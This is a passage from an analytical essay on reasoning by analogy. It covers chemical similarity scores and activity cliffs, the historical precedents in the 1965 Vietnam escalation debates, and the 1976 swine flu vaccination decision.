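To search a database of thousands of chemicals, a computer needs a numerical measure of similarity. The usual method is to describe each molecule by a list of features, such as a ring of six carbon atoms or a nitrogen atom bonded to two carbons, and to record which of them it has. The *Tanimoto coefficient* is the number of features that two molecules share divided by the number present in either. If one molecule has a features, the other has b, and they share c, then

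T = c / (a + b − c)

The sum a + b counts the shared features twice, so the formula subtracts them once. With 40 and 50 features, 36 of them shared, the coefficient is

36 / (40 + 50 − 36) = 36/54 ≈ 0.67

Molecules with no features in common score 0, and molecules with exactly the same features score 1.

The score depends on the list of features, much as Franklin's twelve similarities depended on how he divided them up. If a second list left out 20 of the 36 shared features, the same two molecules would have 20 and 30 features and share 16, so their score would drop to 16/34, or 0.47. Bennekou and colleagues warn that scores from different lists are not comparable and that no single measure suits every case. A cut-off such as 0.7 is therefore meaningful only for a specified list.

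The coefficient also gives every feature the same weight, whether or not it is relevant to the effect, so two molecules can score as nearly identical but act very differently. Chemists call such a pair an *activity cliff*.

Oxymorphone and naloxone are an example. Oxymorphone is a strong painkiller of the morphine family, and naloxone is the drug emergency workers give to people who have overdosed on such painkillers. The molecules differ only in the group attached to their nitrogen atom, which has one carbon atom in oxymorphone and three in naloxone. Both bind to the same receptors, but oxymorphone activates them, while naloxone occupies them without activating them and so blocks the painkiller.

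A simple way to score the pair is to treat every atom except hydrogen as a feature. Oxymorphone has 22 such atoms and naloxone 24, and all 22 occur in naloxone in the same arrangement. Schaumann's two drugs score much lower. Morphine has 21 atoms and meperidine 18, and the fragment usually credited with their shared effect has 13:

| Pair | Shared atoms | Tanimoto coefficient | Does the second drug relieve pain like the first? |
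|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine and meperidine | 13 | 13/(21 + 18 − 13) = 0.50 | Yes |
| Oxymorphone and naloxone | 22 | 22/(22 + 24 − 22) = 0.92 | No, it blocks the effect |

Relying on the higher score would have meant rejecting the sound inference and accepting the dangerous one. The analogy between naloxone and oxymorphone does not support the dangerous inference, but it does correctly predict that both drugs bind to the same receptors.

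Some differences do not affect the score. Dextromethorphan, a common cough medicine, is the mirror image of levomethorphan, a strong morphine-like painkiller. If the list of features ignores how atoms are arranged in space, the pair scores exactly 1.

Bennekou and colleagues think that lists of *structural alerts*, fragments known to change a chemical's effects, could catch most cliffs. But chemists can list only the fragments whose effects they have already seen, so, like mathematicians before Dehn, they can miss an important difference that no one has discovered yet.

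### Automated read-across

In a 2018 paper in *Toxicological Sciences*, Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues tested how far a computer could do read-across on its own. They assembled more than 866,000 records of chemical properties and hazards, largely from company files at ECHA, and measured similarity with a version of the Tanimoto coefficient. One program copied ordinary read-across by predicting a hazard from similar chemicals whose hazard was known. A second also used all the other recorded properties and hazards.

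They compared the programs with the animal tests. For six kinds of test, they looked at chemicals that laboratories had tested more than once. A repeat gave the same result 78% to 96% of the time, but when the first test had found harm, the repeat found it only 50% to 87% of the time. The first program scored 70% to 80% and the second 80% to 95%, and the paper concluded that automated read-across could outperform the repeatability of animal tests.

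The comparison was unfair to the programs in one respect, because the two sets of percentages measure different things. The programs' figure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The figure for animals is simple agreement, which is high whenever most chemicals are harmless. If a first test finds 100 of 1,000 chemicals harmful, and a repeat test finds 50 of those harmful and 864 of the other 900 harmless, the two tests agree 91% of the time, but the repeat test's balanced accuracy is only 73%.

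A program could predict the result of an animal test better than a repeat of the test does, because tests are subject to random error. If each test has a 10% chance of error, independent of the others, two tests agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A program that was always right would agree with either test 90% of the time. But this advantage applies only to random errors, because a program trained on animal results learns to predict those results and will repeat any consistent error in them.

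Other specialists in such models, including Vinicius Alves and Alexander Tropsha, criticised the work in the same journal in 2019, partly over the quality of the data. Company files are difficult to learn from. If a file contains a result that a company read across from a similar chemical, a program that predicts that result only reproduces an earlier analogy. If the database contains both an acid and its sodium salt, a program can score well on one by copying the result for the other, which is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new kind of chemical.

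Regulators do not let programs make the decision. Bennekou and colleagues prefer predictions that follow from the data with as little expert judgement as possible, but they think an expert must make the final choice of source chemicals, citing activity cliffs as one reason. Cartlidge says nobody can yet fully automate the assessment of read-across. For the hardest questions, such as harm from repeated doses, ECHA does not accept a computer model or a cell test as a full replacement for the animal test, although a company may use either to support read-across.

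## Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in the Vietnam decisions of 1965

In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send large numbers of American troops to fight in Vietnam. He and his advisers judged what would happen partly by comparing Vietnam with earlier events. They argued most about the Munich agreement of 1938, the Korean War and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Johnson could not order a test to check these comparisons, as a regulator can when an analogy between two chemicals seems too weak.

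### The decision and the three precedents

In 1954, after communist-led forces had beaten France in its colonial war in Indochina, a conference in Geneva divided Vietnam in two. Communists governed the North from Hanoi, and the United States supported a non-communist government in Saigon, which was soon fighting communist insurgents, the Viet Cong. Early in 1965 Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign against the North. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, a chapter of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes what forced the next decision: the bombing had not brought Hanoi to negotiate, another Saigon government fell on 12 June, and officials expected a Viet Cong offensive that would cut South Vietnam in two.

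Johnson described his options to the National Security Council on 27 July. He could use the heaviest bombers against the North, leave, or stay at the existing strength. He could also ask Congress for large sums, call up the reserves and put the country on a war footing, or send his commanders the troops they wanted without taking those steps. He had already chosen the last. According to ADST, an oral-history organisation for American diplomats, he authorised 44 battalions on 22 July, when fewer than ten were in Vietnam. At the peak, more than 540,000 American troops were serving there, and more than 58,000 died in the war. The North captured Saigon in 1975.

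At Munich, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Within a year he had occupied most of the rest of the country and invaded Poland. According to *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy* (Record, 1998), American leaders concluded that giving way to an aggressor invites more aggression and makes the eventual war worse.

In June 1950 communist North Korea invaded the South. American troops, fighting under the United Nations flag, drove the invaders back and then advanced towards the Chinese border. China sent in its army and pushed the Americans out of the North, and the war ended in 1953 with South Korea intact. Dien Bien Phu was the French base in northern Vietnam that fell on 7 May 1954, and France then gave up the war.

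| | Munich | Korea | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes in Vietnam | A wider war if aggression succeeds | Further communist attacks if this one succeeds | No clear implication |
| Chance of success | Good, if the response comes early | Good, since South Korea survived | Poor |
| Main danger | Waiting too long | Provoking China | A long war, lost abroad and unpopular at home |
| Course favoured | Resist, with no particular limit | Fight within limits | Negotiate and leave |

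### What a precedent does for a decision-maker

The fullest account of how these comparisons affected the decision is Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), which draws on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials. Khong argues that a precedent helps someone facing an unfamiliar crisis to define the situation, see what is at stake and find a possible response. It also helps them evaluate each possible response by indicating how likely it is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

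The Korean analogy served all of these purposes. An official who saw Vietnam as another Korea would define the conflict as an attack by one state on another, although much of the fighting in Vietnam was among southerners. He would think that the policy of containing communism was at stake, that it was right to help the victim, and that American troops could succeed. But he would also remember November 1950, when the Chinese army attacked after American troops had come close to China's border.

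Khong's most distinctive claim is that the memory of Korea explains the form of the intervention. Munich gives a reason to fight but none to hold back, so alone it would support the heaviest bombing as much as the option Johnson chose. Dien Bien Phu gives a reason to leave. Only Korea supports both intervening and limiting the intervention. Johnson's government increased the bombing of the North in steps, kept it away from the Chinese border for a long time, and never invaded the North. It also sent troops without calling up the reserves, since a call-up might have alarmed Beijing and Moscow.

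The Korean War influenced how officials thought about China, including those who opposed the war in Vietnam. George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, thought the danger of Chinese entry was a reason to stay out. He wrote in the later *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that China would enter the war beyond some point, that nobody in Washington knew where that point was, and that the Americans had misjudged it in Korea.

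China sent engineers and anti-aircraft units to North Vietnam but never fought American troops on the ground. Nobody can tell whether this was because Johnson's limits worked or because China would have stayed out of the ground war anyway.

### Ball's objections to the Korean precedent

Ball had rejected the comparison with Korea as early as November 1961, when two of President Kennedy's advisers proposed sending combat troops. *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s* (White, 2007) quotes him telling officials at the Pentagon that the problem was "not one of repelling overt invasion" but of entering a revolution with strong anticolonial feeling behind it. He warned Kennedy that within five years the United States would have 300,000 men in Vietnam's paddies and jungles, and Kennedy told him he was crazy.

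In the autumn of 1964 Ball wrote a memorandum of 67 pages that challenged the assumptions behind American policy. He dictated it at home in the early mornings, because he did not want to involve his staff. Part of it set out the differences between Vietnam and Korea:

| Korea in 1950 | Vietnam in 1964 |
|---|---|
| The United States had a United Nations mandate | It relied on a request from Saigon and a regional treaty |
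| Many other countries gave substantial help | The United States was fighting almost alone |
| The South had a stable government | The South had one coup after another |
| The people were newly independent and ready to fight | The people were tired after almost twenty years of war |
| An army invaded across a recognised border | Fighters infiltrated slowly, and the insurgency had local support |

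Two of these differences are critical to the chance of success because they concern things that helped produce the result in Korea. In Korea the task was to push an army back over a border and then hold it there. In Vietnam many of the enemy lived among the people the Americans had come to defend, so holding the border would not have ended the war. Holding the countryside also required a government that people there would support, and Saigon did not have one. The United Nations mandate matters more to whether intervention was legitimate than to whether it would work.

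*From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (Robinson, 2011) lists many similarities that Americans notice between the two wars: both took place in East Asia, set a communist north against a non-communist south, and became limited wars that divided opinion at home. Most of these are weak evidence about whether intervention in Vietnam would succeed, and some, such as the controversy at home, should have worried an official who favoured it.

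Ball sent the memorandum on 5 October to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. It offered four options, and Ball preferred a political settlement. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the group did not formally discuss it until 7 November. In the meantime William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, wrote a 42-page paper that did not try to answer all of Ball's points.

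Ball recalled in a 1971 interview (Johnson Library, reproduced by ADST) that McNamara treated the memorandum "like a poisonous snake" and was horrified that anyone would put such things on paper. Rusk and Bundy were more tolerant. Ball had not wanted to distract Johnson during the election campaign, so by White's account the president did not see the memorandum until February 1965. Johnson found it fascinating, asked why he had not seen it before, and called a meeting to discuss it. At the meeting, which took place after American bombers had begun attacking the North, McNamara said that Ball had greatly exaggerated the difficulties.

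Ball kept sending memoranda to Johnson, who read them and, Ball remembered, argued over particular pages without looking at the text. On 1 July 1965 Ball proposed a compromise settlement. In his text, published by Teaching American History as *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*, he accepted that withdrawal would do short-term harm but thought his colleagues greatly overestimated it.

### The French precedent

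Ball thought the French experience was the better guide. As a lawyer he had advised French government agencies during France's war in Indochina, and he told Johnson he had heard McNamara's arguments before. French officials had also counted enemy bodies and compared casualty rates, and they had always had a new plan that would win the war with a little more effort.

In *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, a memorandum to Johnson dated 30 June 1965 and reproduced on the website Digital History, McGeorge Bundy concluded that the likenesses between the two cases were superficial. He argued that France had been trying to restore colonial rule, while the Americans had come at the request of the South Vietnamese government. France was unstable and deeply divided, while 62% of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis. France had also fought for seven years against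 an enemy that attacked on a much larger scale than the Viet Cong had so far.

The memorandum also gives the size of the forces in both wars. In the early 1950s France and its local allies had 470,000 men against 350,000, or about 1.3 to 1. In 1965 the Americans and South Vietnamese had 320,000 against at most 194,000 Viet Cong, or about 1.6 to 1. But Bundy noted that North Vietnam had a regular army of more than 300,000 that had not yet joined the fighting. If all of it had fought in the South, the communists would have outnumbered the Americans and South Vietnamese by about 494,000 to 320,000. The Americans could send more troops too, so these figures don't show who would have won, but the small advantage in 1965 was no reason to dismiss the French case.

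Bundy was right that the United States was richer and more powerful than France and was not trying to hold a colony. But several of the differences he listed came from comparing France at the end of its war with the United States near the start of its own. After years of war, the French public had lost patience and the government had run out of options. To predict how Americans would feel after several years of fighting, Bundy needed to compare them with the French of 1947, who were also early in their war. American support for the war fell as the fighting went on, and by the end of the 1960s the country was bitterly divided.

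He also wrote that without American support South Vietnam "would quickly succumb to Communist domination". The government that France had supported was just as dependent, but he gave this similarity no weight. It matters because a protector finds it hard to leave a government that cannot survive alone, whatever the protector's motives.

### Reasoning or justification

Some historians and political scientists doubt that precedents had much effect on the decision. They think leaders decide on other grounds and then search history for supporting examples, which are easy to find for almost any policy. Record thinks Munich mattered, but that fear of a backlash at home if Johnson abandoned South Vietnam to the communists did as much as anything else to bring about the war.

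Khong replied that officials used the same precedents in private, where they had no public to persuade. They cited Korea most often there, but also cited others. At a White House meeting on 21 July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared hesitation over Vietnam with the Western powers' inaction before Munich.

Private mentions of precedents are good evidence that leaders don't cite them only to win over the public, but weaker evidence that they don't cite them to win over one another. Suppose an official who really reasons from Korea has a 90% chance of mentioning it in private. If an official who only wants to justify a choice has a 10% chance of doing so, a private mention multiplies the odds of genuine reasoning over justification by 9. If that chance is 60%, because officials also have to persuade the president, a private mention multiplies the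 odds by only 1.5. Lodge was trying to persuade Johnson, so the second case applies to his remark.

Better evidence comes from what a precedent led people to do against their inclinations. Officials dwelt a great deal on the Chinese attack of 1950, the part of the Korean story that counts against fighting, which someone who wanted only a justification for war would have no reason to do. The limits they set on the war were consistent with this concern. This is the strongest support for Khong, but the limits have other explanations. China bordered North Vietnam and had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, so a prudent official might have feared it without thinking of Korea. Johnson also wanted Congress to pass his social programmes, and calling up the reserves would have set off a debate about the war.

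According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, there is reason to think Johnson's advisers also favoured gradual steps because they believed that carefully measured doses of force would produce predictable responses from Hanoi. If China had been far away, officials who were restrained only by the fear of China that Khong describes would have had no reason to hold back, while those who believed in measured pressure would still have increased the bombing step by step. Both motives probably influenced officials, so the records of particular decisions are more informative than the overall pattern. If officials removed a target from a list because it was near China, the memory of Korea is a likely reason. If they held back a target far from China so that they could threaten it later, the theory of measured pressure explains the decision better.

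Timing can also separate reasons from justifications. According to White, Johnson told his advisers two days after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 that he would not lose in Vietnam, so the precedents cited in 1965 cannot have caused that determination. But he spent most of 1964 resisting advisers who wanted a harder line. How to fight was still undecided when officials compared Vietnam with Korea, so Khong's account is more convincing about the form of the intervention than about the decision to intervene.

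The advisers' careers also suggest that the analogies influenced their policy views. Rusk, who had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when North Korea invaded, relied on the Korean precedent. Ball had worked with the French and relied on theirs. These experiences came some fifteen years before the decisions of 1965, so neither man could have chosen them to suit his policy. But they do not fully explain the men's views. White notes that Ball also believed that the United States should concentrate on Europe, and that he stayed silent at several critical moments. He supported the overthrow of South Vietnam's president in 1963 and helped to draft the 1964 resolution that let Johnson use force.

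Ball's recollections also count against Khong. Someone who expected Vietnam to turn out like Korea should have thought success likely, but Ball recalled that when he asked William Bundy about the chances of one measure of escalation, Bundy put them at 10 or 15%. This was a single measure, recalled several years later. McNamara was more confident, but Ball attributed his confidence to the disparity in resources between the two sides, which McNamara thought he could express in numbers. If Ball remembered correctly, at least two of the main officials did not base their estimates of success on Korea.

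The way officials responded to criticism is weak evidence of whether precedents shaped their decisions or only justified them. Khong thought that people who have adopted a precedent interpret new information to fit it, which would explain why Ball's list changed so few minds. But people defending a policy they had already chosen would also ignore the list. To tell these explanations apart, a historian would need to find an official who gave up a policy after learning that the precedent behind it was faulty.

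### Why people reach for the wrong precedent

Psychologists have run experiments on how a past case comes to mind, and the results are easier to interpret than those of a war. In experiments published in 1980 and 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray will destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray harms neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

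Some of the students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode if a large force passes over them, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. About 10% of students solved the puzzle without reading the story, about 30% solved it after reading the story without a hint, and about 75% solved it when the experimenters told them the story might help. The story therefore raised the success rate by 65 percentage points with the hint but by only 20 without it, so fewer than a third of the students who could have benefited from the parallel saw it unprompted, though they had read the story only minutes earlier.

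Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh (1987) then investigated what makes a parallel come to mind. In their story, technicians mend the broken filament of an expensive light bulb by aiming several weak beams at it. In some versions the beams were lasers, which are similar to the rays in the tumour puzzle, and in others they were ultrasound, which is less similar. The technicians used weak beams either because a strong one would break the glass, which matches the danger to healthy tissue, or because no single machine was strong enough. The kind of beam is a surface feature because the solution does not depend on it, while the danger of breaking the glass is part of the structure of the problem.

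When both features matched, about seven in ten students solved the tumour puzzle without a hint. When only one matched, between a third and two-fifths did, and when neither matched, about one in eight did. Once students knew that the story was relevant, the kind of beam made little difference, but the reason for using weak beams still mattered. Surface likeness affects whether people think of a case much more than how well they can use it. Gentner found a similar difference in memory for stories. People who read new stories were reminded far more often of earlier ones with similar characters and settings than of those with similar plots, but they judged similar plots to be the better basis for an inference.

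Korea was likely to come to mind in 1965 because it was recent, in Asia, and had also involved a communist north and an anti-communist south. None of these features determines whether foreign troops can defeat an insurgency. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) note in *Learning From Yesterday, Today* that the historian Ernest May concluded from his study of American policy that officials tend to take the first comparison that occurs to them without testing it. May later worked with Richard Neustadt on a method for comparing likenesses and differences before relying on a precedent.

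Irrelevant details can remind people of a past war even when they do not realise it. Thomas Gilovich (1981) asked Stanford students what the United States should do about an imaginary crisis in which a large dictatorship threatened a small democracy. They all read about the same crisis, but with different incidental details. In one version, officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, refugees fled in railway boxcars, and the text called the expected attack a blitzkrieg. In another, the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, refugees fled in small boats, and the attack was a "quickstrike".

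Students who read the details associated with the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention than those who read the details associated with Vietnam, yet the two groups gave similar answers when Gilovich asked how similar the crisis was to each war. This matters for Khong's debate because Gilovich assigned the details at random and the students had no earlier policy to justify, so the experiment shows that a reminder of a past war can change a recommendation. But the students read only one short text, and the effect might be smaller for an adviser who studies a crisis for months and has far more information.

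Other research suggests that people are better at finding deep parallels outside the laboratory. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar found that people who had to invent their own analogies for a political problem mostly chose cases that looked quite different on the surface. The contrast may come from the task, since people making an argument search for a case with the right structure, while people reading a puzzle wait for something to come to mind. But people also search this way to justify a choice they have already made, so a structurally apt precedent in a speech doesn't prove that the speaker reasoned from it.

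### What precedents do to public opinion

Leaders who justify decisions with precedents presumably expect the precedents to persuade people. Blair and colleagues tested this in three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, using imaginary crises set in 2030. Everyone in a scenario read about the same crisis and the same presidential decision, but only some read that the president justified the decision with a historical analogy.

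| Study | Participants | Crisis and decision | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,166 | China invades Taiwan; strong military response | Munich |
| | | China builds a base in Panama; naval blockade | Cuban missile crisis |
| 2 | 1,809 | Mass killing in Myanmar; military intervention | Bosnian war |
| | | Nuclear crisis with Iran; limited strike | Vietnam or the Philippine–American War |
| 3 | 1,469 | China invades Taiwan; strong military response | Munich, compared with other justifications |

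On average, the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with a precedent than without one. The Vietnam and Philippine precedents had no detectable effect. Blair and colleagues suggest that this is because these wars were reasons against overthrowing Iran's government, not for the limited strike the president ordered. The other effects generally held for both Democrats and Republicans, and precedents of failure were no more persuasive than precedents of success.

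Citing a precedent changed opinions of the president most. It raised favourable views of his qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for the belief that the policy would succeed and 5.8 for the belief that its benefits would exceed its costs. People seem to have taken the precedent partly as a sign that the president knew what he was doing. That inference is unsafe, because a leader can cite Munich without checking whether the current case resembles it.

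In the first two studies, participants who read no precedent read no other justification either, so the results may show only that a reason is better than none. In the third study, some participants instead read that the president was following his gut feeling that China had expansionist aims, and others that experts at the Defense and State Departments had reached that conclusion. The Munich precedent did better than gut feeling (p = 0.034; chance alone would produce so large a difference about 3% of the time) but did not differ significantly from the experts' conclusion (p = 0.413).

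The result for experts does not show that precedents and experts are equally persuasive. If the study divided its participants evenly among four groups, each had about 367 people. If their answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.1, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.16 points. The average effect of a precedent across all three studies was only 0.2 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for either one.

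Real wartime speeches had less effect. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky referred to each country's own past when he addressed foreign parliaments. For *Your Past is my Present* (2025), Menon, Abramson and colleagues showed extracts from these speeches to people in four countries. The British read about the Second World War, Americans about Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Germans and Israelis about the Holocaust. The extracts stirred emotions that matched their content in all four countries, but support for helping Ukraine rose only in Israel.

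Menon and colleagues point out that Israelis thought their government was doing too little for Ukraine, which would have left more room for a speech to increase support. This is plausible, but it rests on one country that differs from the others in many ways. Germany is the most useful comparison because its extracts also referred to the Holocaust, yet support there did not rise. So the effect of a precedent depends on the audience as well as the event.

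In their experiments, Blair and colleagues asked people whether a president had chosen well in an imaginary crisis, about which they had no earlier opinion. Menon and colleagues asked whether people would support more aid in a war they had already heard a great deal about, and the speaker was a foreign leader asking for help. Johnson's position in the summer of 1965 was somewhere between the two, since he was an American president explaining his own policy, but most Americans already had a view of the war.

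## The 1918 influenza and the American vaccination campaign of 1976

In March 1976 health officials told President Gerald Ford that a new influenza virus resembled the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918 and 1919. Like Johnson when he sent troops to Vietnam, Ford had to act on a precedent he could not test, and he asked Congress to fund enough vaccine for the whole country. The feared pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign in December after some vaccinated people became paralysed. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for the next health secretary, reconstructs the decision from interviews and official files.

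### The outbreak at Fort Dix

Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, filled with recruits in early January 1976, and many soon fell ill. Most of those with influenza had the common strain, A/Victoria. But some had a virus that the state laboratory could not identify, and by 13 February three laboratories had recognised it as a type that normally infects pigs. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, count 13 soldiers who went to hospital or died with this virus, only one of whom died. From antibodies in other recruits' blood, they estimate that it infected about 230 recruits, or about 142 on a stricter count. In March 1976 officials had a rougher estimate of up to 500.

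The virus then disappeared. In the second half of February, army doctors tested 95 patients with fever at the fort and found A/Victoria in 55 and the swine virus in none. Health officials in and around New Jersey confirmed 301 influenza infections that winter, all A/Victoria.

The link with 1918 was itself an inference, because scientists did not learn to isolate influenza viruses until the 1930s. According to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, the inference rested on antibodies in survivors of the 1918 pandemic and on a belief that the virus had later passed into pigs in the Midwest. Experts were also worried because hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to the new virus and many specialists expected a pandemic soon. The week the virus was discovered, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the *New York Times* that pandemics had come every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and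 1968.

### From a possibility to a certainty

On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that nobody there equated the virus with that of 1918. The committee agreed that companies should make vaccine for everyone, and the companies had to start within weeks, while they could still get enough fertilised eggs to grow it in. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

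Officials described the threat in stronger terms as the advice moved up. In a memorandum, the CDC's director, David Sencer, called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and presented making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, "go or no go". David Mathews, the health secretary, then told the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and was projected to kill a million Americans. On 24 March Ford asked a group of scientists for objections, heard none, and announced a $135 million programme.

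Sencer and Millar, the campaign's manager, later defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), writing that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and compared the threat with those of 1957 and 1968. But the second "fact" in Sencer's memorandum was the virus's relation to the 1918 virus and the number of Americans who died then, so the CDC helped prompt politicians to make the comparison.

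### The campaign and its end

Trials in the spring showed that a single dose worked poorly in children. Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers. In August, after an unexplained outbreak among war veterans in Pennsylvania had briefly looked like swine flu, Congress agreed to let injured people sue the government instead of the manufacturers. Vaccination began on 1 October, and by 16 December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, though Sencer and Millar give the figure as 45 million. Over the same months doctors found only a few cases of swine flu, nearly all in people who had been near pigs.

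In late November doctors began to report vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis that spreads up the body. The early data suggested that vaccination multiplied the risk by eleven, to about 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, about 380 of 40 million vaccinated people would develop the syndrome and 20 would die. Doctors were looking unusually hard for side effects, which could have inflated the count, but Sencer and Millar report a consensus that the excess appeared to be real. Officials could not yet state the risk on a consent form, so they suspended the campaign on 16 December. It never resumed on a large scale.

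### Neustadt and May's method

Neustadt and May set out their method for checking precedents in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes its exercises, three of which suit this case:

1. List what is known, what is unclear and what people presume.
2. When someone offers a precedent, list its likenesses to the present case and its differences from it.
3. Ask what new evidence would change a presumption. Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's question", after the professor whom nobody answered in 1976.

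The first exercise, applied to March 1976, gives this table:

| | Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Recruits infected one another, but nobody had found the virus elsewhere | Whether it would return | A new type of virus brings a pandemic |
| Severity | One known death, and up to 500 infections | How dangerous it would be to other people | It might be as deadly as in 1918 |
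| Speed | Vaccine takes months to make and two weeks to protect | How fast an outbreak would travel | Vaccination would come too late if it waited for an outbreak |
| Safety | Earlier influenza vaccines had a good record | Rare side effects | The risk was negligible |

The presumption about spread rested on very few cases. One committee member said that a pandemic had always followed a new strain. But scientists could have missed strains that infected a few hundred people and died out, as the 1976 strain did, in which case the record would contain mostly strains that spread widely. Pandemics also came at irregular intervals. A history of the previous 250 years, which Neustadt and Fineberg cite, found gaps of 10 to 49 years between definite pandemics.

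The second exercise brings in the rival precedents:

| | New to most people? | Same type as the Fort Dix virus? | American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Yes | Probably | About 546,000 |
| 1920s | No | Probably | Mild illness |
| 1957 | Yes | No | More than 60,000 |
| 1968 | Yes | No | Fewer than in 1957 |
| Fort Dix, 1976 | Yes, for those under 50 | | 1 |

The figure for 1918 comes from *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. The comparison with 1918 seemed apt because, of the pandemics in the table, only that one matches the Fort Dix virus in both respects. But the 1957 and 1968 viruses were also new to most people and were not nearly as deadly, and in the 1920s the type alone did not make the virus deadly either. Perhaps the combination did in 1918, but it had occurred only once.

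Nobody knew why the 1918 virus killed so many people, so nobody could say whether the Fort Dix virus shared the cause. In Bartha's terms, the argument about severity had no clear prior association. One difference was plainly relevant, because many victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors could treat with antibiotics by 1976. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* (2025) observes that anyone who uses a historical analogy is committed to causal claims. Lists of likenesses and differences can expose such a claim, but they do not show whether it is true. According to Donato, May also advised further discussion unless officials had found at least three likenesses and three differences. Ford's advisers could easily have met that standard without learning which likenesses and differences mattered.

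The fear of another 1918 made some response almost inevitable, but it did not by itself justify vaccinating people before the virus reappeared. The case for vaccinating early depended on CDC staff's presumption that air travel would spread the virus across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. If they were wrong, the government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited.

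Both sides found support in the timing of the 1918 pandemic. Sencer and Millar note that influenza broke out at an army camp in the spring of 1918 but did not become widespread until late summer, so the virus's disappearance from Fort Dix did not prove the country was safe. Alexander thought such a delay would give officials time to act after a warning.

### Acting on a weak analogy

Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. A rough calculation supports them up to a point. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the lowest of the committee's private estimates. Suppose also that a pandemic had a 2% chance of killing a million people, as Mathews feared, and would otherwise kill 60,000, as in 1957. The expected number of deaths is then

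0.02 × (0.98 × 60,000 + 0.02 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1,600

If vaccinating 200 million people prevented half of these deaths, it would save about 800 lives on average, while Guillain-Barré syndrome would kill about 100 people. So even a weak analogy could justify acting. About three-quarters of the expected deaths come from the milder kind of pandemic, so the case for vaccinating depended little on the comparison with 1918.

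However, the same figures do not show that officials should have injected the vaccine at once, because that depended on how likely a pandemic was and how many lives a delay would lose. A stored vaccine harms nobody unless a pandemic comes, so its expected toll is 2% of 100 deaths, or 2. Injecting everyone early is better only if waiting would lose more than 98 of the 800 lives, or about one in eight. If the chance of a pandemic was 20%, that threshold falls to about one in a hundred.

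Officials had to order the vaccine in March, but they could have waited to decide whether to vaccinate everyone, because the first injections were six months away. By October there had been no outbreak anywhere, even in the southern hemisphere, where winter had just ended. If this had cut the chance of a pandemic from 2% to 0.2%, vaccinating everyone would have saved about 80 lives on average and caused about 100 deaths. Nobody knew how many deaths the vaccine would cause until December, although the head of the CDC's surveillance team had expected some neurological side effects.

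The government never made this revision. In July Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists privately thought the odds were falling, but the word "unknown" did not convey this. If officials had written down a figure in March, Ford could have asked for an updated one.

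Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* he writes that his position rested on what science could offer in an unprecedented situation.

### Whether the method would have changed the decision

Some people asked the right questions in 1976, but it made little difference. When Alexander raised the option of storing the vaccine, Sencer, the chairman, had already dismissed it and did not pursue the point. In June Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, proposed training volunteers who could vaccinate a neighbourhood in a day or two if the virus returned. The advisers still voted to go ahead with mass vaccination, partly because state officials said their plans had gone too far to change.

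The officials also feared being blamed for inaction, so they might have chosen to vaccinate even after filling in the lists. A colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Mathews thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had ignored a chance of 2% or 5%.

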